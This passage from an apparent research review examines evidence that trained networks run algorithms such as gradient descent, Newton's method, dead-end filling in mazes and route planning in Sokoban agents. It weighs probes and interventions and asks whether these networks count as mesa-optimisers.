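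von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described these networks well. Besides taking gradient steps, GD++ transforms the inputs in each layer:

x_j ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) x_j

where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in directions where they vary most. Suppose the sum of squared inputs is 5 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.05, the sums become about 2.8 and 0.9. The directions now differ by a factor of about 3 instead of 5, so a single step size suits both better.

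The predictions of a network that applies the same layer twice agreed very closely with those of GD++ on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones did not hurt performance. For a network with five separate layers, the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for every layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly on familiar data but less well on inputs far outside the training range, and averaging the weights raised the loss.

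The ten tuned numbers are far fewer than the network's weights, so the agreement is still informative. However, the researchers chose GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, which makes the result less convincing than a prediction made in advance. In networks deeper than two layers, they also clipped all values to between −10 and 10, both in the network and in the reference algorithm. Clipping limits how large either error can grow, so for these deeper networks, similar errors far from the training range are weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

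Ordinary transformers with softmax match gradient descent even less well. One softmax layer with a single set of attention scores could not match even one gradient step. With two sets, the layer can subtract one result from the other and roughly cancel the distortion from softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues did find agreement in networks with softmax and the usual normalisation after slightly changing the architecture, but it was worse than with linear attention.

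The data format also matters. Their construction assumes that each position holds both an input and its output. When they put inputs and outputs at separate positions, as most studies do, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before the network's performance jumped, its first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring position. This suggests the first layer was joining each input to its output, much as the first layer of an induction circuit does.

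### Newton's method

In ordinary transformers, Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting algorithm changed with depth. On problems with eight coordinates, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A short run of gradient descent underfits in much the same way as ridge regression, so these results could reflect an iterative method that gets closer to the least-squares solution as layers are added.

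The method need not be gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that multi-layer attention can carry out faster procedures such as Newton's method. For least squares, the slow part is dividing by the sum of squared inputs, or inverting a matrix when there are several coordinates. Newton's method starts with a rough guess m for the inverse and improves it by repeating

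m ← m (2 − m Σ x_i²)

Multiplying m by Σ x_i y_i then gives a slope. In the running example, the two sums are 5 and 10. With m starting at 0.1, the slopes compare with those of gradient descent as follows.

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of error that remains. Every Newton estimate in the table is also a gradient-descent estimate, reached after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Finding a slope of 1.875 inside a network would therefore not show which method produced it. The methods can be distinguished by how quickly the estimate moves through the series from layer to layer.

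Fu, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023) and found that each middle layer of a trained transformer advanced by roughly three iterations of Newton's method. In the table, three iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, so a network that took one plain gradient step per layer would soon fall far behind. The transformers also coped with inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Such inputs slow gradient descent badly but affect Newton's method much less.

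This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in those networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because other procedures that correct for curvature, such as GD++, also converge quickly.

### A trained network that divides

A network could also calculate the least-squares formula directly, without iterating. The formula requires division, but attention only multiplies and adds. Akyürek and colleagues had pointed out that transformers can divide using layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by the standard deviation of its entries.

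*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) used this to build a two-layer transformer that computes least squares for a line with an intercept. The first layer subtracts the means from the inputs and outputs, and the second divides their covariance by the variance of the inputs.

The trick works on the running example, where the slope is 10 / 5. The network scales the 10 down to 0.01 and forms the vector (5, 0.01, −0.01, −5). The vector's mean is zero and its standard deviation is almost exactly 5/√2, because the two large entries dominate. Normalisation turns 0.01 into 0.01 × √2 / 5, and undoing the fixed scaling gives 2, so the network has divided 10 by 5 without trying any candidate slopes.

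Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this design, with different data and initial weights, and tested whether they divided in this way. In a network that follows the construction, the standard deviation inside the second normalisation should be proportional to the variance of the inputs. The correlation between their reciprocals was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs. In one of those runs, a single value in the last layer had a correlation of −0.99 with the least-squares prediction. When Hagiwara set all the other output weights to zero, the network's predictions stayed close to least squares, so the network was using this value.

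Among the other eight runs, two networks had almost the same test error, 0.00072 and 0.00074, but correlations of 0.91 and 0.10. The most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51. Networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data had evidently learned different ways to compute the same line, and their accuracy did not show which way each had learned.

The set-up favoured a direct formula because the networks trained on the least-squares predictions themselves rather than on noisy outputs, and a penalty on the input and output weights encouraged compact solutions. Hagiwara also notes that two layers may be too few for enough gradient steps. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a non-iterative solution, but not that larger transformers use one. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026),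 masks the query so that it cannot disturb the averages, and the construction then no longer needs a large number of examples. Hagiwara again reports that trained networks use it.

### Probes for intermediate quantities

Researchers rarely know of a construction detailed enough to compare with the weights of a large network. They can instead train probes to read the intermediate quantities that an algorithm would compute. Akyürek and colleagues did this for a 16-layer transformer and regression problems with four coordinates. Their probes recovered the sum of products Σ y_i x_i from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. In the running example, these quantities are 10 and 2.

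The order suggests that the network forms the products first and then turns them into weights. It does not show which method the network uses, because the least-squares formula, gradient descent and Newton's method all use the sum of products and end at or near the least-squares weights.

A more specific target comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next element of artificial sequences, in which a hidden rule turns each state into the next. When each position can use only earlier positions, stacking one-step layers gives a slow and biased version of gradient descent, so they proposed a different construction. Its early layers gradually transform the current state s into

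(S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s

where the columns of S are the earlier states and λ controls the strength of a ridge-like penalty. One gradient step with this preconditioned input then gives the regularised least-squares prediction. In the running example, with a negligible penalty, the early layers would turn the query 3 into 3/5 = 0.6, and the final step would multiply it by 10 to get 6.

The transformation becomes more accurate with every layer, so probes for the preconditioned input should also improve layer by layer. The researchers conclude that their trained networks contain a gradient-based mechanism spread over several layers. But finding 0.6 with a probe does not by itself distinguish this mechanism from a direct formula, because the formula also has to divide by 5 at some point.

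The construction also requires each position to hold two consecutive states, and trained networks met this requirement. A linear probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output, while states further back were much harder to recover. When each observation revealed only part of the state, the network would need several earlier observations, and the probe could recover them. Both predictions succeeded, but a researcher would also expect the first from an induction circuit, which marks each position with the state before it.

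Successfully probing for a quantity that an algorithm computes is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The network may not use the quantity, and the probe may do part of the calculation itself. Suppose the activations hold the sums 10 and 5. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to divide one by the other and output a slope of 2, even if the network never divides. Akyürek and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so this possibility applies to their results. They point out that the probes did poorly on the input layer. That rules out a probe that does the whole calculation from the raw examples, but the probe could still finish a calculation that the network leaves incomplete.

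In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes of language models. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a network's activations. In the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a high score means the probe can memorise them from the words' identities. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score reveals little about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that many commonly used probes had low selectivity.

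As a different control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on data in which every weight was always 1, so that it could predict without learning anything from the examples. Probes recovered the sums of products significantly less well from this network. The sums are therefore not available in just any transformer that processes such sequences. But the second network did not need to keep information about the examples, and if that information was missing, a probe would fail even if it did most of the calculation itself.

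A control closer to the random labels would keep the original network and change the quantity being probed for. A researcher could flip the signs of a fixed half of the outputs and probe for the slope that least squares would then give. This slope is about as hard to calculate as the real one but useless for the network's prediction. If a probe recovered both slopes equally well, it would probably be calculating them itself rather than reading them from the network.

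### What an intervention would add

Changing the activations would show whether the network uses what the probe finds, and could also distinguish iterative methods from a formula. Suppose a network has reached a slope of 1.5 after two gradient steps, and a researcher changes its activations to what they would be at a slope of 0.5. If the later layers continue gradient descent, the next step again halves the distance to 2, which moves the slope to 1.25 and partly corrects the change. If the network is instead calculating 10 / 5 and the researcher changes the 10 to a 5, the division gives 1, and nothing in the formula corrects it.

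The researcher would have to change the right activations. In the construction with linear attention, a slope of 0.5 corresponds to errors of 1.5 and 3 on the examples and a prediction of 1.5 for the query. Setting all three to these values leads to the correction just described. If the researcher changed only the prediction, the later layers would not correct it, because their updates depend on the errors and not on the current prediction. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network does not run gradient descent.

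Akyürek and colleagues read their network's activations but did not overwrite them. The comparisons between trained and constructed layers are stronger evidence than the probes because they involve changes to the weights, but the clearest comparisons concern networks with one layer or one repeated layer.

### Whether gradient steps make a mesa-optimiser

von Oswald and colleagues described their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers because the networks fit a model to the examples by gradient descent while they run. In the later study, von Oswald and colleagues gave a narrower reason for the name, which is to emphasise that the mechanism is "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model". That explains "mesa", but it leaves open whether the mechanism is an optimiser.

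There is a good case that gradient descent inside a network is still an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use gradient descent as an example of one, and it would be odd if running it inside a network changed that. Each layer improves on an earlier solution, and the activations contain the errors that define the objective. Ordinary gradient descent needs only the gradient, so the network can count as an optimiser even though it never calculates the total squared error or compares two candidate slopes.

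The case for calling this search is weakest for a single layer. One step from zero is a similarity-weighted sum of the outputs, and calling it a search adds nothing. The number of steps is also fixed by the number of layers, so the network cannot continue when the error is still large. With several layers, the network produces a sequence of improving solutions, and it seems reasonable to call this a limited form of search. But it searches only for a line that fits the examples, not for actions or plans, and squared error on the examples is close to the objective that the network was trained on. Mesa-optimisers were a worry because they might competently pursue a different objective from the one used in training, and these experiments don't show that.

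Whether the "mesa-layer" designed by von Oswald and colleagues is an optimiser depends on the definition. The layer returns the solution that minimises a regularised squared error. It computes this solution with an exact formula that it updates after each new observation, without trying alternatives. The mesa-layer and Hagiwara's dividing networks are both optimisers if the term covers anything that returns the minimum of some objective, but neither is under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because neither searches.

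The label "mesa-optimiser" also doesn't indicate how well a network learns. Zheng and colleagues apply it to a single layer that fails on sequences with normally distributed starting values, while Hagiwara's network fits an unfamiliar line almost perfectly by dividing one number by another.

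## Maze solvers that work on larger mazes

Mazes let researchers test a network on problems much larger than any in its training data. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9 and tested them on 10,000 of size 13 × 13. These sizes include the walls between cells, so the small mazes have 25 cells and the larger ones 49. The network receives an image of the maze and must mark the route from start to finish. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the whole route exactly.

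The networks are recurrent, meaning they apply one block of four layers repeatedly with the same weights. Each layer updates every pixel from the pixels around it by the same formula, so the network accepts images of any size. Researchers can also run the block for more iterations than it ran in training.

With 20 iterations, as in training, the recurrent networks solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more, they solved over 70 per cent. Ordinary networks have separate weights in every layer, so they cannot run for longer in this way. They also did worse at equal depth. With 44 layers, they solved 22.5 per cent of the larger mazes, against 29.7 per cent for recurrent networks.

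Schwarzschild and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm, unlike a memorised answer, can handle larger problems if it runs for longer. Their networks also solved larger mazes when run for longer, and the marked route usually became more accurate with each iteration. They wrote that their results raised, more than answered, the question of whether networks can behave like algorithms.

Researchers have also treated a benefit from extra iterations as a sign of planning in agents that solve box-pushing puzzles. In maze solvers, this benefit is fairly weak evidence because each layer passes information only between nearby pixels, so almost any method would need more iterations to carry information across a larger maze.

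### Running for thousands of iterations

The early networks often got worse if they ran for too long. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it.

The first, recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration, so errors that build up in the activations cannot erase the problem. The second is a change to training. The researchers run the network for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the answer in a further random number. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration. The full training loss is

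L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive

where L_full is the error after a complete run of 30 iterations and L_progressive is the error after a random restart. For mazes, the best α was only 0.01.

On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97 per cent on average and networks with recall alone solved 83 per cent. Networks without recall failed at this size. Bansal and colleagues also tested 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, which have about 400 times as many cells as the training mazes. With 2,000 iterations, their networks solved 74 of these and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. The paper also shows a solved 801 × 801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations.

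After 50 iterations on 13 × 13 mazes, the researchers replaced the networks' activations with zeros or with activations from a different maze. Networks with recall recovered and solved the maze in their input. When the researchers moved the finish two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the route within a few iterations. The paper concludes that such a network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

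Stored answers to 9 × 9 mazes cannot explain these results, so the networks must have learned some procedure that works when repeated. The results do not show what that procedure is.

### Filling in dead ends

The training mazes and the larger test mazes had no loops, so exactly one route connected any two cells. A network therefore did not have to compare routes to find the shortest.

Dead-end filling is a simple method that works on larger mazes. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, a dead end has only one passage to the rest of the maze. Removing the dead end leaves the solution intact and may turn its neighbour into a new dead end. The maze below starts at A and finishes at I.

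```
A---B---C
    |   |
D---E   F
|   |
G   H---I
```

In each round, the rule removes every cell that has at most one remaining neighbour, except the start and the finish. The first round removes F and G, and the second removes C and D. No more cells qualify after that, and the remaining cells, A, B, E, H and I, are the route.

This works for a loop-free maze of any size. After each round, the remaining cells are still connected and have no loops. If any of them are off the route, there is a dead end other than the start or finish, so the rule has more to remove. It never removes a cell between the start and finish on the route, because each of these cells keeps its two neighbours on the route. A larger maze takes more rounds if its side branches are longer, but the rule stays the same.

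The rule does not use distances or compare routes. It also does not represent the objective of reaching the finish, since the start and finish are just two cells that it leaves unchanged.

Suppose that we now open the wall between E and F. The cells B, C, F and E form a loop.

```
A---B---C
    |   |
D---E---F
|   |
G   H---I
```

The rule removes G and then D, but every cell in the loop has at least two neighbours, so the removal stops. Two routes remain, A–B–E–H–I with four steps and A–B–C–F–E–H–I with six. A method that compared route lengths would return only the shorter one.

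A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a network with Bansal and colleagues' design on 9 × 9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. According to the resulting post, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the network first marks dead ends as off the route, then spreads this label back along each branch. The label spreads past a junction only once all but one of the branches there have it. Another post, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, gives essentially the same rule for such networks. The plotted outputs are some evidence for this rule, but they show only one maze, which has no loops.

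The bare rule also cannot fully explain what Bansal and colleagues' networks do. It only removes cells, so it could not recover after someone replaced its state with the solution to another maze. The networks do recover, so they must have some way of restoring cells.

### Changing something other than size

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues' study, which they call DT-Net, on mazes that differed from its training data in ways other than size. They also tested PI-Net, a network by Anil and colleagues that computes its answer from a fixed point, a state that further iterations would leave unchanged.

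The first experiments confirmed the earlier results on size. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at every size tested, up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59 × 59.

Knutson and colleagues then added loops by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability. Both networks' accuracy fell rapidly as this probability rose from zero, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't help. DT-Net's wrong answers typically contained the loops, as dead-end filling's do. When they ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, its output was identical to DT-Net's in 98.8 per cent of cases. The cases where both were wrong are the most informative, because every correct method gives the same answer on a loop-free maze. PI-Net's outputs often looked similar to dead-end filling's but lacked some segments,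 so exact agreement was low.

The position of the start also mattered. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When the researchers allowed it to have several neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent for DT-Net and from 100 to 94 per cent for PI-Net. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes. If the start in the first example is B, it removes A and the other side branches and leaves B–E–H–I. DT-Net therefore does not run exactly this algorithm, although the two nearly always agree when the start is a dead end.

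DT-Net may have come to depend on familiar inputs, as the regression networks that failed outside their training subspace had. If the start has one neighbour, that neighbour must be on the route, so DT-Net could have learned the shortcut of marking every neighbour of the start. This would never have caused a mistake in training, but with the start at B it would wrongly mark A and C. Knutson and colleagues found that errors were often at or next to the start, were more common when the start had more neighbours, and were about as frequent in large mazes as in small ones, which fits this shortcut. However, some answers lacked large parts of the route, which the shortcut would not explain.

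### What a larger maze can test

Success on larger mazes is evidence only against explanations that predict failure there. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find shortest routes, works outward from the start and records each cell's distance from it. It finds the same route as dead-end filling in every maze without loops.

| Procedure | Larger loop-free maze | Maze with a loop | Start with several neighbours |
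|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to 9 × 9 mazes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dead-end filling | Solves | Can leave extra routes | Solves |
| Dead-end filling that marks every neighbour of the start | Solves | Can leave extra routes | Can mark extra cells |
| Breadth-first search | Solves | Finds a shortest route | Solves |
| DT-Net | Solves, up to 99 × 99 | Usually leaves extra routes | Fails on 28% at 9 × 9 |

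A correct answer is equally probable under dead-end filling and breadth-first search, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for both 59 × 59 and 801 × 801 mazes. One nine-cell maze with a loop is enough to distinguish the two methods.

Later work has continued to use maze size to test whether a network has learned a general procedure. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network whose attention moves along the route through a 39 × 39 maze. The paper presents this as suggesting a general procedure rather than memorisation, then tests the network on larger mazes. The attention's movement is some evidence against dead-end filling, which works inwards from the tips of side branches. Larger mazes of the same kind cannot show whether the network compares routes.

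*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tests the two dimensions separately, with one benchmark for sizes up to 201 × 201 and another for 30 × 30 mazes that often have several valid routes. Because the second benchmark has its own training set, it tests whether a network can learn to handle such mazes, but not what a network trained only on mazes without loops would do on them.

### Hidden states and retraining

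Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks succeed by converging to a fixed point. To check this, Knutson and colleagues recorded DT-Net's hidden states, the activations it carries from one iteration to the next, over iterations 3,001 to 3,400, and counted the separate clusters and loops these states formed. The network ended up alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes at 9 × 9, and in at least 88 of 100 at each larger size up to 59 × 59. In a few mazes it alternated between two loops of states.

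This did not affect its answers, because the output layers can translate different hidden states into the same route. PI-Net always converged to a fixed point but made more mistakes on large mazes. Convergence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened to make a loop, so opening each with probability 0.01 puts at least one loop in about 15 per cent of mazes. This small change greatly improved accuracy across their test mazes, especially for networks of DT-Net's design. But as they added more loops to the training data, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm. Dead-end filling no longer fits the training data once loops appear. The methods that do fit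 must choose between routes, which may be harder to learn in a form that works on mazes of any size.

A third design, IT-Net, handled loops better than the other networks when all of them had trained only on loop-free mazes, so the lack of loops in training did not fully determine how a network handled them.

### Dead-end filling with an explicit objective

A model with very few parameters can learn dead-end filling. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained an 18-parameter model on solved 30 × 30 mazes. It solved every test maze, while recurrent networks with up to 27 million parameters did not. Its parameters are penalties for combinations of values within a 3 × 3 window, and they make each step remove one dead-end cell. Hoover and colleagues warn that high scores on such puzzles do not show that a model can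 handle harder tasks. They had to extend the model for mazes where the answer depends on each cell's distance to the goal.

Their model is awkward for any test of whether a system has an objective, because they wrote it as descent on an energy, a score for a complete marking of the maze. Each step lowers the score. A simpler energy of this kind adds 1.5 for every marked cell and subtracts 1 for every passage between two marked cells. Unmarking a dead end removes 1.5 and adds back 1, so the energy falls by 0.5. Unmarking a cell with two marked neighbours removes 1.5 and adds back 2, so the energy rises by 0.5.

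In the loop-free example, the fully marked maze has an energy of 9 × 1.5 − 8 = 5.5. Removing the four side cells lowers this to 3.5, and the descent stops there because removing any one cell of the route would raise it to 4. But marking only the start and the finish gives an energy of 3, so a more thorough search would erase the route. The descent gives the right answer because it starts from the fully marked maze and gets stuck at the route before reaching this lower energy.

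A system that computed this energy and chose steps that lowered it would arguably be an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Counting neighbours produces the same steps without computing an energy, and the evidence from DT-Net does not distinguish the two methods. The FAR AI post calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, though the author considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. This ability shows that the procedure is general, but dead-end filling can also connect any two points, and it does so without searching among routes.

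## Sokoban agents that behave as if they plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along it. If no target lies along that wall, the level is already lost, although the player can keep moving long afterwards. Other mistakes are harder to see, such as pushing a box onto a target where it may block another box's only path to its own target.

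Unlike a wrong turn in a maze, a wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, so a player who tries moves and corrects mistakes afterwards will often fail. The usual training rewards add to the difficulty. The agent (the program that chooses the moves) gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately but may make the level impossible to finish. A network that solves unfamiliar levels therefore seems to have worked out the consequences of its moves in advance.

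### Planning defined by behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent that solves almost all unfamiliar Sokoban levels of the standard difficulty. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the network learned from rewards alone, without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Many definitions of planning require an explicit look-ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues asked what to call a network that imitates such a planner almost perfectly, and took "a behaviourist approach", which measures planning by what the agent does. This is close to the position Block attacked with his lookup table.

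They proposed three criteria for judging whether an agent behaves like a planner. A planner should handle new layouts easily, because it works out a solution for each board. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are usually easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also perform better when it has more time to compute.

Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the 3 × 3 patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. On every pass, each layer also receives a copy of the board and a summary of the whole grid. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation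 it began several moves earlier, but no part of the design resembles a tree of possible futures.

### Results on the three criteria

Guez and colleagues trained on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid that includes the outer wall, and tested on levels not used in training. They compared the DRC with ordinary networks and with three designs with some built-in planning structure. I2A runs a learned model of the game forward, ATreeC builds a small tree of future states, and VIN mirrors a standard planning algorithm.

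| Network | Planning structure built in | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | No | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | No | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Yes | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet and the plain convolutional network are feed-forward, so they pass each board through a fixed stack of layers once and keep no information between moves. They still solved 96 and 92 per cent of new levels. With these networks as the rival explanation, a solved level has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, against the ResNet and 1.08 against the plain network. Over thousands of levels, the gap in solve rates is large enough to tell the networks apart, but it could reflect any difference in skill. Planning structure does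 not consistently go with higher scores either, since all three networks that have it did worse than the plain convolutional one.

The gap is wider on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained both designs again for 2 billion steps. The DRC solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels and the ResNet 59.4 per cent. But part of this difference reflects general skill. After 500 million steps, the DRC solved 97.9 per cent of standard levels, the same as the ResNet at the end of its training, and at that stage the DRC's lead on medium levels was only about 7 points.

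The network also did well with more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5 per cent. The performance of DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, fell by 18.5 per cent. An earlier study had reported a 34 per cent drop for I2A.

Guez and colleagues tested learning from little data by restricting the training set to 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the larger network, DRC(3,3), overfitted less than DRC(1,1). It solved 6.5 per cent fewer new levels than training levels, while DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 per cent fewer. But both networks have the same basic design, and the experiment did not include the feed-forward networks, so it cannot show that learning from few levels requires planning.

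For the last criterion, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more passes over the same board. The DRC then solved about 5 per cent more medium levels, but the LSTM without a grid did not improve. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign that the network refines its strategy through a series of identical steps. This is the most specific of their tests, but as with the maze solvers, extra passes may help only because information takes time to cross the grid. The test doesn't apply to feed-forward networks, because they keep no memory of earlier passes.

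### Reading planned moves from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They defined a planner more strictly than Guez and colleagues had, as an agent that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two labels on each square. One label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not do so again. The other gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. They then trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activations earlier in the episode.

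Each probe had 160 parameters and read the 32 numbers stored for one square. A probe can do part of a calculation itself, but one this small can hardly work out a route across the board. Bush and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. Letting a probe read the surrounding 3 × 3 patch of activations barely helped, so the network seems to store each mark at the square it concerns.

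When the researchers drew all the marks on the board, the marks mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once during the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first and was replaced by a longer one, or two boxes exchanged targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the marks became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra passes.

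Their main evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the revised routes, and they describe this evidence as suggestive. A route that appears and then disappears could result from an evaluation, but a local rule that erases marks next to a wall would also produce this. Dead-end filling similarly erases side branches without evaluating any route.

To find out whether the marks affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route, and its correct-direction vector to the first square of the long route. They did this in 200 levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes and 200 where it had to push a box to a target. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent took the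 long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route, and the agent completed the rest. This result is expected if the agent builds its routes from these marks, and it is much stronger evidence of this than the probes alone. But the levels were simple and handmade, and each offered only one alternative to the blocked route.

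Bush and colleagues also compared checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps. The more accurately probes could read the marks, the more additional levels the agent solved when it was given extra computation before acting. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### Plans fifty steps long

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult levels from the standard dataset. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to a standard training level takes 30 steps. A rule based only on the next move or two would not need this information.

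Their intervention changed the planned direction at the relevant box's square, and the box then went that way in 49.3 per cent of about 24,000 cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. Counting an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. Changing the agent's own planned steps had much less effect, with 7.1 and 20.7 per cent on the same two measures. Apparently, planned box moves take priority and the agent's steps follow from them.

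When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually dropped the inferior plan they had imposed and formed a better one. An agent that merely followed stored marks would have kept to the imposed plan. The researchers also note that the network may have malfunctioned in some of these cases, because they had changed one square while the marks on all the others were still inconsistent with the change.

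### Pacing before the first push

The agent often starts a level by walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them within the first five steps, and concluded that the agent paces to get more passes through the network before it pushes a box.

Two comparisons support this. On hard levels, the plan was worse when a cycle began than at the same point in levels without one. The probe scored 51 and 68 respectively, where 100 means perfect predictions. The score also rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 outside them. This second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve.

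The interventions are better evidence. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equally long pause, the agent made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Training had evidently favoured delay itself, and the original agent could delay only by walking in circles.

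Pacing also helps explain the benefit of thinking time that Guez and colleagues found. In levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. With six steps to think, it waited until the plan covered more of the level. The agent does not seem to represent that it is pacing, since a probe for this did poorly. It may simply have learned to keep away from the boxes while its plan is weak.

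### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, traces the plan to particular weights. The memory of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, store future movements. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through one square in different directions at different times.

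To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had kept from the previous step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3 per cent. Changing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of attempts, slightly more often than the earlier probes had. They found that the probes had also used channels that merely correlate with the plan.

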